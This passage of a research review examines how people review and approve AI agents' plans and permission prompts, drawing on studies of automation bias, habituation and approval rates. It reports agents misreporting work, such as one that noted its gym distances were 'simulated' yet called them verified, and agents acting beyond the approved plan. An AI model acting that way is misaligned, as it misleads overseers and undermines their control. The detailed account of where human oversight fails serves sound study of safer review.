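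Chen and colleagues also tried two additions. The first was an explanation that told participants whether the plan was correct and where it failed. The score for GPT-4o's plans rose to 1.76, but participants no longer had to find the error themselves. In the second, participants picked a step from which GPT-4o should rewrite the plan, then judged the new plan. Their score was 1.38, slightly lower than without the rewrite, and their trust was slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may assume a revised plan no longer contains the error and read it less critically. If so, a programmer who has sent a plan back once should be careful with the second version.

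Flaws are also harder to notice in a well-written plan. When a colleague writes a clear, well-ordered plan, it is some evidence that she has thought about the problem, because writing it took effort. But a language model writes in clear, numbered steps whether or not it has understood the task. One participant in the study by He and colleagues mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

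In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical," one wrote, "so I would believe it is correct." The researchers tested three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different questions, but it fits what the participants wrote. A sensible sequence of steps reassured them even when the agent had carried out one of them badly.

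Explanations can have a similar effect. Kaufman and colleagues attached a plain-language comment to most of their assertions, and on the whole the comments did not help programmers judge the assertions. Comments that left out or added a condition led to more mistakes than accurate comments did, and they made programmers more confident than they were with no comment.

People also choose between plans by appearance. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) showed 126 people pairs of AI-written plans for 300 maths and trivia questions and asked which plan would help them more. Each person then answered the question using one of the two plans, chosen at random. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one in 52% of the maths pairs and 56% of the trivia pairs, while chance would give 50%. People did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with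 one they had picked.

Balepur and colleagues had a GPT-4o agent follow the same plans. The plan people preferred worked better for the agent in 55% of the maths pairs and 49% of the trivia pairs, so their preferences were no better a guide to which plans would work for an agent.

People liked short plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated the words of the question. In one pair of maths plans, everyone chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over one that led to the right answer but ended with a needless instruction to round the result. Most of the plans in this study were valid, and nobody had asked the participants to look for errors, so the results concern how well people predict a plan's usefulness. Approvers must also make this prediction when they decide whether a plan will work.

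Omissions are hard to find because a reviewer who checks whether each step is right won't come across the missing one. Kaufman and colleagues describe a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The AI-written assertion checks the result when the answer is yes, but not when it is no. What is written in the assertion is correct, but half of the function's behaviour goes untested. When the researchers asked ten developers to think aloud, many compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause. This is a good way to find a clause that contradicts the documentation, but it can easily miss an omitted clause.

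The results do not show that omissions are the hardest errors to spot. In the experiment by He and colleagues, even fewer people distrusted the repair plan, which visibly included an extra step, than the credit card plan, which was missing one. However, the two plans differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a test of forcing questions, also used plans with planted errors, including a missing step, but its design does not allow a comparison between types of error.

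The reviewer may also not yet know what she wants. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to have the agent find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. One participant noticed that it had returned five of the six and decided that was "probably good enough". Several others changed the task once they saw part of the result, for instance by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu.

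Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Three participants noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and they variously wanted to use the average price, the highest price or only the weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two of the twelve participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because he happened to be watching at the right moment.

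A plan is flawed only in relation to what someone needs, so reviewers cannot fully check it until they have decided what that is. For example, an analyst reviewing an agent's plan to merge customer records may not have decided whether a married couple should count as one customer or two. Marketing wants to send the couple one catalogue, but accounts needs to know which of them owes money. The analyst may not notice this conflict until she opens a merged record, by which time the agent has already deleted the other spouse's record.

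### Errors that arise only in execution

Some errors arise only when the agent carries out the plan. Suppose the analyst corrects step 2 so that the agent must match both names and addresses. The agent then writes a script that treats "Anna Berg" and "anna berg" as different names, and many duplicates remain. The analyst could not have found this mistake by reading the plan, because it did not exist when she approved it.

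In the experiment by He and colleagues, the plan for a trip to Japan was sound and included a step for the user to choose one of the proposed routes. During execution, the agent chose the first route itself, although only the second matched the request. When participants left the agent to work alone, it produced a correct result in at most 6% of runs. When they could approve or correct each action, the figure was higher, but still only 22% or 23%.

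Across all the errands, He and colleagues counted 717 runs that began with a top-rated plan, and 235 of them ended with a wrong result. Even a reviewer who caught every flaw in the plans would therefore have received a wrong result in about a third of the runs. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but filled in a detail incorrectly, such as the route number. In most of the others, it failed to produce a usable action at some step. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5.

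Balepur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they examined 100 failed attempts to follow their least helpful plans. Both people and the agent usually failed because they carried out a correct step badly. One trivia question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. The more popular plan had people look this up with a single search, but when one person tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan divided the work into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the answer. The first plan contained nothing false, but nobody could see how the search tool would respond without trying it.

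Agents also fill in missing information as they work. The aquarium task required a child's ticket price, and in six of the twelve completed attempts the agent could not find one and estimated it. Only three of the six people affected noticed, and none of them got the right answer. A plan might well include the step "find the ticket prices", and a reviewer would have no reason to object to it.

An agent's trace often contains a warning before anything visibly goes wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter agents' work on long tasks, found that in 68 of the runs studied, or 72%, the trace contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action before the first symptom appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent verifying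 a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. That note was good reason to stop the run, but a reviewer would have seen it only by reading the trace, long after approving the plan.

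## Why do trained professionals accept wrong proposals from a machine?

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes a simulation in which four out of ten airline pilots accepted a computer's proposal to fly between two severe thunderstorms. Nine of the ten had worked out a route in another direction before deciding, so at least three of the four who accepted the bad route had an alternative. All ten had looked at the weather radar. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain much of why the four accepted the proposal.

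Automation bias is another reason professionals accept wrong proposals. Psychologists who study it distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence that contradicts it. The analyst at the mail-order firm makes an error of commission if she approves the rule that one email address means one customer. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't think to ask for a backup because the agent's plan has no step for one.

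### An aid that was right 88 times out of 100

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment on both kinds of error that she also published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew a much simplified aircraft on a computer screen. They had to keep a circle on a moving target with a joystick, which took constant attention. At the same time, they had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

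Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Of the 100 events over eight sessions, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Skitka told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a gauge or the map on the same screen contradicted each one. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

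Even so, the aid improved the total score. Aided students responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and unaided students to 83.7. A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so human judgement added almost nothing to the aided group's total. Aided students caught some of the aid's mistakes, but they also got about five events wrong where the aid was right.

The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, who had seconds to respond while steering with the other hand. A professional reviewing a written plan has more time and more at stake. But the experiment isolates the effect of the aid, because both groups faced the same events on the same instruments. The students who missed the unannounced events could read the gauges, but with the aid running they looked at them less, or at the wrong moments.

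### Attention, trust and responsibility

Parasuraman and Manzey's widely cited 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributes people's acceptance of wrong proposals mainly to where they direct their attention. People who have several things to do turn their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. This is often sensible, since a person who checks everything the machine does gains nothing from using it. It fails when the machine is wrong, and usually nothing alerts people that they need to check.

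In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid paid less attention to the gauges but steered no better than students without it. They also found the tasks just as difficult and reported the same effort. People can therefore check less without feeling that they are working less, which may be why their own accounts of their diligence are unreliable.

Excessive trust is a less convincing explanation. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed about 81%. They likewise thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was again 94%. They underrated the aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Trust did make some difference, since the table of correlations shows that students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions followed fewer of them. (Skitka's own summary of that result has it the other way round.)

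Errors were more closely connected with students' views about responsibility. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, as did students who believed that it made their responses more accurate. These correlations don't show whether the beliefs came before the errors. A student who had followed the aid throughout might well say afterwards that it had been in charge.

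People can also hand responsibility to each other. In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together, all with the aid. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but the co-pilot also had to solve a sheet of multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals.

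If one person misses about 31% of the unannounced events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10% of them. The pairs did worse than that, so either the partners overlooked the same events or each watched less carefully because the other was there. Psychologists call the second effect social loafing, and Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. A company that requires two people to approve an agent's plan may be adding less protection than it thinks, especially if the second person sees that the first has already approved.

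### Thirty pilots and a computer's route

The experiment by Layton and colleagues is much closer to plan approval. A flight plan has many interdependent parts, and the pilots had time to study it. All 30 were professionals, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot was told about four flights that had run into bad weather and had to decide what the aircraft should do.

The researchers varied how much the computer contributed. Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, time and the best altitudes. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route that stayed within limits they set, such as no more than light turbulence. For the last ten, the computer displayed a proposed route at the start of each case. The experimenters told them, "You may accept either of these plans or develop your own", meaning the proposed route or the original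 one.

| Flight and computer's proposal | Pilots drew routes themselves | Computer proposed on request | Computer proposed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: efficient route close to a storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 2: northern route, better than the southern one | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Case 3: eastern route between severe storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Case 4: northern route, slightly shorter | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

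The table shows how many pilots finally chose the computer's route or, in Cases 2 and 4, a route in the same direction. Pilots who drew their own routes never saw the proposal.

In Case 1, every pilot went north of the storm, but most of those who drew their own routes left a wider margin. Layton and colleagues attribute this to what each pilot had to look at. A pilot drawing a route had to choose one leg at a time. At some point he zoomed in to decide whether to turn south toward his destination or keep going past the storm. The close-up showed how near the shorter leg came to the forecast storm, and he began to wonder whether the forecast was right.

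Pilots given a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it appeared to clear the storm. One of them had first studied the radar and decided to go north, so he was still using his own judgement. He compared the computer's route with his general idea of a good one, and they matched. "That looks like about what I would have in mind," he said. But he never faced the small decision at which the pilots drawing their own routes became doubtful.

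The researchers had missed it too. They had predicted in general terms that the computer's proposals would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not foresee that this would matter in Case 1. Both routes in that case were acceptable, so no harm resulted.

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with widespread thunderstorms. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed flying through a gap in the storms that could easily close. A person who knows Texas thunderstorms has good reason to distrust such a gap. The pilots who accepted the proposal had usually considered the better route to the west, but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third. They then fell back on the computer's route without examining its risks as closely. One later told the researchers that he actually preferred the western route.

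Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a word for the pilots' behavior. The pilots did search for evidence, but they required an alternative to be good enough to displace the proposal without holding the proposal to the same standard. The analyst could make the same mistake with her customer records. She might consider matching on names as well as email addresses, reject the idea because people misspell names, and approve the original rule without asking what is wrong with it.

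The numbers for Case 3 are small. If the computer's proposal had no effect, a difference at least as large as four pilots against one would still occur by chance in about three out of ten experiments of this size. The difference in Case 1 is much harder to attribute to chance. Making people do the planning themselves also does not guarantee a good plan. One pilot in Case 3 arrived at the eastern route on his own. He chose each leg by asking only which next point looked safer, and never compared the two directions as a whole.

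A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. A brittle system tends to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate, and the usual remedy is to let a person make the final decision. Smith concluded that this remedy is weaker when the person sees the computer's recommendation early in her own evaluation, because the recommendation affects how she sees the situation as well as how she compares the options. Plan approval nearly always works in this order, since the reviewer usually starts thinking about the task in detail only when she sees the agent's plan.

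### When automation needs a pilot's consent

Aviation researchers have also studied approval as a safeguard. Under "management by consent", automation acts only after the pilot explicitly agrees. Pilots like this arrangement, and in a survey of 206 airline pilots, most of those who preferred it said that it kept them in control. Pilots leaned more toward letting the automation act first and stepping in if necessary when time was short, the workload was high or the task was unimportant. About 78% had at some time been surprised by what their automation did.

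In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether consent protects pilots in practice. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances, the instructions that air traffic controllers send to aircraft. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance contained two goals that could not both be met. In others, the clearance was fine, but the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The researchers also varied the time pressure and the design of the display. An earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), lists graphic displays, text displays and a data link feature for handling clearances among the conditions they compared.

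Pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, so they consented to actions they should have stopped. They did worse under time pressure. They had particular trouble with conflicts in how the automation carried out a clearance, and most often missed the ones where it did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes an extra action that pilots don't expect. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the approach. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which makes the old limits useless. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to respect the old limits. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they check whether the runway has changed, and it has.

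Olson calls this expectation-based monitoring. A pilot works out what the automation should do and checks the instruments that would confirm it. This is efficient, and it catches an expected action that fails to happen. It is much worse at catching an additional action, because the pilot has no reason to check the display that would show it. A reviewer of an agent's plan can easily work the same way. The analyst checks that the agent will merge the duplicates and move the invoices, as she asked. If the merge also resets each customer's mailing preferences, she has no particular reason to look for that.

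Reviewers may also miss an error when they look in the right place. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Another simulator study, from 1999, shows how people can approve a proposal with less understanding when a system saves them work. The system loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically, so pilots no longer had to enter them. Pilots using it were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly began to climb, some looked for a fault in the autopilot. Typing in the altitude seems to have kept pilots aware of how high they were.

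Time pressure makes people use less information and hold on to the first strategy they adopt, according to research that Olson reviews. He connects this with the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had accepted an unexpected straight-in approach and were in a hurry. They mistakenly entered "R" for a navigation point called Rozo, but the flight computer matched it to a beacon in nearly the opposite direction and produced a precise, executable route there. The aircraft turned toward the beacon while descending among mountains, and the crew took almost a minute to realise that they were off course.

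Consent can also become a formality when the proposal is too complicated to judge. Olson argues that a pilot can in practice lose his authority to a decision aid if he cannot assess whether its reasoning is valid, even though he can refuse its proposals. He is still legally responsible for the flight. A manager who approves an agent's plan for a database she does not understand is in much the same position.

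### Does expertise protect?

The pilots in the experiment by Layton and colleagues were all experts, and their performance had no apparent relationship to the amount or type of their flying experience. Expertise may still have helped them. The experiment did not test beginners on the same cases, and pilots with several thousand hours may learn little about thunderstorms from another thousand. But the result shows that people with long experience of a job can still accept a poor plan for doing it.

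Expertise seems to offer slightly more protection in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong recommendations while they were reading mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. Accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, but the less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow the bad advice. In Mosier's research on pilots, however, the experienced ones were more susceptible to errors of omission.

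These results are easier to reconcile if expertise has two separate effects. Experts are better at recognising an error once they look at the right evidence, but they may look less often because they have watched similar systems work correctly for years. The advantage of advanced programmers in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues mostly reflects the first effect, because nearly everyone there was already looking for problems. The second effect can have more influence during routine work in a cockpit or an office.

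Professionals may also know their subject without knowing how the machine works. The pilots knew how thunderstorms behave, but in Case 3 they also needed to recognise that the computer treated the forecast as certain. An accountant may know how to reconcile two ledgers but not know that an agent silently skips the rows it cannot read. Both the pilots and the accountant know enough to reject the result, but they lack the information that would prompt them to use that knowledge.

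### Accountability, instructions and training

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would reduce their errors. Professional pilots flew simulated flights in which the cockpit automation sometimes failed. Pilots whom the researchers held accountable did not do significantly better than the others. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

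The evidence that companies should cultivate a sense of responsibility instead of imposing it is weak. The researchers noticed only after the fact that pilots who felt accountable checked more, and conscientiousness may explain both. The finding that imposed accountability didn't help is better supported, because the researchers controlled who was accountable. A rule that makes the person who clicks "approve" answerable for the outcome may therefore do little to improve the review, even though it settles who takes the blame.

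The same study found that pilots often "remembered" seeing evidence that had not been there. They had expected certain instruments to confirm what the automation was doing, and when describing their decisions later, they reported that the instruments had. If programmers' memories work the same way, some who tell interviewers they checked a plan against the code may be honestly mistaken.

Telling people to check is not very effective either. In Skitka's experiment with individuals and pairs, some participants learned that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges, while others learned that they must. The stricter order made no reliable difference. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. Perhaps a reminder that accompanies every instruction, right or wrong, soon carries no information. (The next section deals with what repetition does to attention.)

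Only one kind of training helped. Skitka told a third group that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described errors of omission and commission, and explained how to avoid both. This group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training and 3.31 after the order to verify. The lesson is short and cheap, so the improvement is worth having, but these students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the other groups.

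The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense because a wrong instruction gives the student an occasion to remember the lesson, whereas catching an unannounced event requires scanning the gauges through long stretches when nothing is wrong. Likewise, a reviewer who has heard about automation bias may question the steps in a plan more sharply but be no better at noticing a missing step.

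### Explanations that leave out the weak point

An explanation should help a reviewer by giving her more to check. Olson notes that cockpit automation gives pilots plenty of feedback on what it is doing but little on why, and that crews need the reason to resolve a conflict. In 1994, an Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the co-pilot accidentally switched on a mode for aborting the landing. The crew kept pushing the nose down while the autopilot acted to raise it, and they never found out why the aircraft was resisting them. A plain statement that the autopilot was commanding a climb would have helped them a great deal.

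That kind of explanation reveals a goal the crew did not know about, but much of what accompanies a recommendation only supports it. The flight-planning computer displayed the fuel, distance and arrival time for each route, and pilots used these figures to confirm their choice. One chose the proposed route after noting that it was shorter and left "plenty of fuel at arrival". The figures were correct under the computer's assumptions. But the computer could not calculate how likely the forecast was to be wrong, so the screen did not show this, and the pilots who relied on the screen rarely raised it themselves.

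A system's explanation of its recommendation will tend to have the same gaps as the recommendation. If an agent has overlooked the possibility that two customers share a mailbox, its explanation for matching on email addresses will not mention it either, however well written. Consistent with this, plain-language comments did not on the whole help programmers judge AI-written assertions in an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. Asking "Why did you choose this rule?" invites the agent to defend its choice, so it is probably more useful to ask "What would have to be true for this rule to fail?", which at least directs the agent toward what it may have missed.

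### When distrust is the costlier mistake

People sometimes plan worse without a machine's advice, so distrusting every proposal cannot be the way to avoid accepting bad ones. In Case 2 of the flight-planning experiment, the storm looked smaller to the south, but the wind made the northern route better. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south. They used about 3% more fuel and arrived about eight minutes later than they would have going north. Three of the ten had not looked at the wind map. The computer had taken the winds into account, and 19 of the 20 pilots who could get its advice went north. In Case 3, one pilot without that advice flew around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required.

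In three of the four cases, the computer's route was acceptable and often more efficient than the routes these pilots drew themselves. The pilots never saw a proposal, so strictly speaking they did not show under-reliance, but their results indicate what a person loses by rejecting a good proposal and working alone.

In Skitka's averages, students with the aid gave 11.2 more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and 6.2 fewer on the 12 that it did not. If all errors are equally serious, the aid is well worth having. It stops being worthwhile once errors on those 12 events are more than about 1.8 times as serious as errors on the other 88.

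That ratio comes from one simulated cockpit, but the reasoning also applies to plans. A programmer who rewrites sound plans for changes she could easily undo probably wastes more effort than she saves. People who worry about automation bias in general terms tend to overlook this wasted effort.

### From a single recommendation to a plan of many steps

Most experiments on automation bias test one recommendation at a time, such as which button to press. A plan contains many recommendations, and the chances of an undetected error add up. Suppose each step has a probability p of being flawed, a reviewer catches a share d of the flawed steps, and the steps are independent. The probability that a plan of n steps keeps at least one flaw after the review is then

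1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

A level of vigilance that seems adequate for one recommendation can be inadequate for a plan of 20 steps, because each step is another chance to miss a flaw. If one step in 100 is flawed and the reviewer catches 35% of the flaws, roughly the share of wrong instructions that Skitka's students resisted in the first experiment, at least one flaw gets through in 0.65% of single recommendations and about 12% of 20-step plans. Neither the flaw rate nor the catch rate is an estimate for today's agents.

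The steps in a real plan depend on each other. A flaw in one step sometimes produces an absurdity in another, which gives the reviewer a second chance to notice the flaw. But steps can also share a mistaken assumption and so appear to confirm each other. In the analyst's plan, for example, every later step is consistent with the rule in step 2.

Other differences make plan review easier than the cockpit tasks. The reviewer does not have to steer while she reads, the text stays on the screen, and she can ask the agent questions. The percentages from Skitka's experiment are therefore probably higher than the rate at which an attentive professional would approve a wrong step.

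But plan review is harder in one respect. The analyst checking the email rule has nothing like the gauges Skitka's students had, which were always right and needed only a glance.

The flight-planning experiment probably applies best to reviewing agents' plans, since its pilots judged whole plans made of connected parts. Its most useful result is that what pilots missed depended on the level of detail they looked at. Pilots who saw a complete route on a national map judged its general direction and missed the leg that came too close to the storm. The pilot who chose the route leg by leg, without comparing the two general directions, ended up between the thunderstorms. A reviewer who reads a plan only as an outline, or only as a series of steps, could make one of these mistakes.

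## What happens to attention after many approvals?

After many harmless permission prompts, a programmer becomes habituated and is less likely to look closely at the next one. People also miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it rarely turns up, because they expect to find nothing. An agent's permission prompts can produce both effects because they look alike and almost all of them are harmless.

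Browser makers and hospitals had this problem long before AI agents existed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. Hospital software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions as they prescribe. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006), a review of the research, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many of these overrides were probably sensible rather than inattentive, since a doctor may already know about the interaction.

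Researchers have measured the effect of rarity more directly, mostly with X-ray images of luggage. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an experiment in which people missed targets four times as often when 1% of the bags contained one as when half did. Trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting extremely rare items. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely find a target look at fewer objects in each bag and decide sooner that it holds no target.

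Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key, and they correct them if they get the chance. Chen and Howe note that asking people to confirm their answer does not help in harder searches. An "Are you sure?" prompt after each approval would therefore help a programmer who pressed the wrong key, but probably not one who never took in the command.

### Why a quick yes usually pays

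Suppose one request in 500 is dangerous, and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. A programmer who reads all 500 spends nearly three hours to prevent one accident. A colleague who approves every request immediately gets the same result on the other 499 and may not learn about the accident for weeks, so nearly everything he experiences gives him reason to think that reading is a waste of time.

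Some readiness to say yes is rational. In signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding on uncertain evidence, a reviewer who wants to keep total costs down should stop a request only if

P(evidence | dangerous) / P(evidence | harmless) > (1 − q)/q × C₁/C₂

Here q is the share of requests that are dangerous, C₁ is the harm from a needless stop, and C₂ is the harm from letting a dangerous request through. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and letting it through does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, the right-hand side is about ten. The reviewer should then stop a request only when what she sees is at least ten times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a harmless one.

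She is then right to approve steps that seem only slightly suspicious. But a command that erases a disk is far more than ten times as likely to be dangerous, so this calculation cannot justify approving one. A reviewer who approves it either didn't read the command or didn't understand it.

### One dangerous command per session

In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

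The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through the automatic check that now replaces most prompts in Claude Code, which stopped 937 of them, or 89%. The table combines the two sets of decisions.

| | Check stopped the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the software check allowed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it caught. The commands the software missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

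Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this decline, but habituation during the session cannot explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command near the start. They may already have had the habit of approving prompts from years of other dialog boxes. They may also have felt that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting, or they may not have recognised the command as dangerous.

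The decline is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to make the swap. Testers who answer without reading probably get through more prompts in a session. If so, they would make up a larger share of those who saw the dangerous command late, and the stopping rate would fall even if nobody became less attentive.

The setting could also bias the overall figure in either direction. People may take less care with code that isn't theirs, and more when they know someone is evaluating them. Because each tester faced only one planted command, the 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven is reliably careful, or that everyone notices about one dangerous command in seven. An employer would choose reviewers differently in the first case and change the prompts in the second.

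Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check wrongly stopped harmless commands. That rate matters because a tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. *EduPanel* (2026), a study in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, reports both rates. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so they were clearly distinguishing wrong ratings from correct ones. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% of ratings that were two points off to 55% of those that were four points off.

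In everyday use of Claude Code, users reject 3% of permission prompts for any reason, which is a rough substitute for the missing figure on how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If the testers' rate was similar, the 17% early in a session means they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent, and the 5% by the end means they barely could. The comparison is only suggestive because it mixes two groups of people.

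### Reviewers who approve more as they go on

A field study of code review suggests a similar pattern over months instead of hours. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how people on GitHub reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. It covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests.

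Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided the pooled reviews into ten groups, from the earliest to the latest. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

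The obvious rival explanation is that the agents' code got better. All the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They acknowledge that if the code did improve, the higher approval rate would be rational. Still, they think habituation fits better, and give several reasons:

- The same projects approved fewer changes written by people over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.
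- The typical size of an agent's pull request stayed the same, so the later ones were not simply smaller.
- In a statistical model of each reviewer, approval rose with the number of reviews the person had done and hardly at all with the date.
- The reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

The first point rules out general leniency, but we would also expect it if agents were improving and people were not. The second shows only that the requests were no shorter, and a change of 50 lines can be trivial or risky. The third is stronger, because a better model should help all reviewers from the day of its release. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. A team may also learn which jobs suit its agent and how to describe them, so that its later pull requests deserve more approvals. This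 improvement would follow the team's experience rather than the date.

Yu and colleagues rely most on the decline in comments. They argue that a reviewer with good reason to trust the agent would approve more while inspecting just as closely. But comments mostly record what a reviewer found, so even a reviewer who reads good code closely will leave few. A reviewer who has learned that an agent is reliable also has good reason to spend less time checking its code.

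The median time between opening a pull request and reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time the request spent waiting, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading the code or read it more carefully. Yu and colleagues suspect that a growing backlog explains most of the rise.

Even in the last group, reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions, which is far from the reflexive approval of permission prompts. Pull requests resemble plans more than permission prompts do, because each one is different and contains many decisions. Attention to plans may therefore fade more slowly than attention to prompts, although nobody has followed plan reviewers for long enough to find out. Habituation and better work by the agents probably both contributed to the increase. To tell how much each contributed, researchers would need to know what share of the approved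 changes contained faults, and whether that share rose with the reviewer's experience.

### How people escape the prompts

Many people respond to frequent approval prompts by getting rid of them. "Every 10 seconds I have to click something," one developer told Salerno and colleagues, which he thought defeated the point of being faster. But in the accompanying survey, 22% said they refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each time.

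The most convenient way to avoid repeated approval requests is to grant a standing permission. Codex, for example, may ask to run a script that replaces a word in a file, and offer to stop asking about "sed -i". That command edits files in place, so a programmer who accepts the offer also allows later edits unrelated to the replacement she wanted.

Rules that allow a whole programming language go further. A user who allows every command starting with "python" has in effect allowed everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic found that 5% of users had allowed every terminal command and another 43% had a rule for a whole language, though it is unclear whether these percentages are of all active users or only those who had written rules. The practice was spreading by about five percentage points every five weeks.

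Asking people to set careful rules in advance does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

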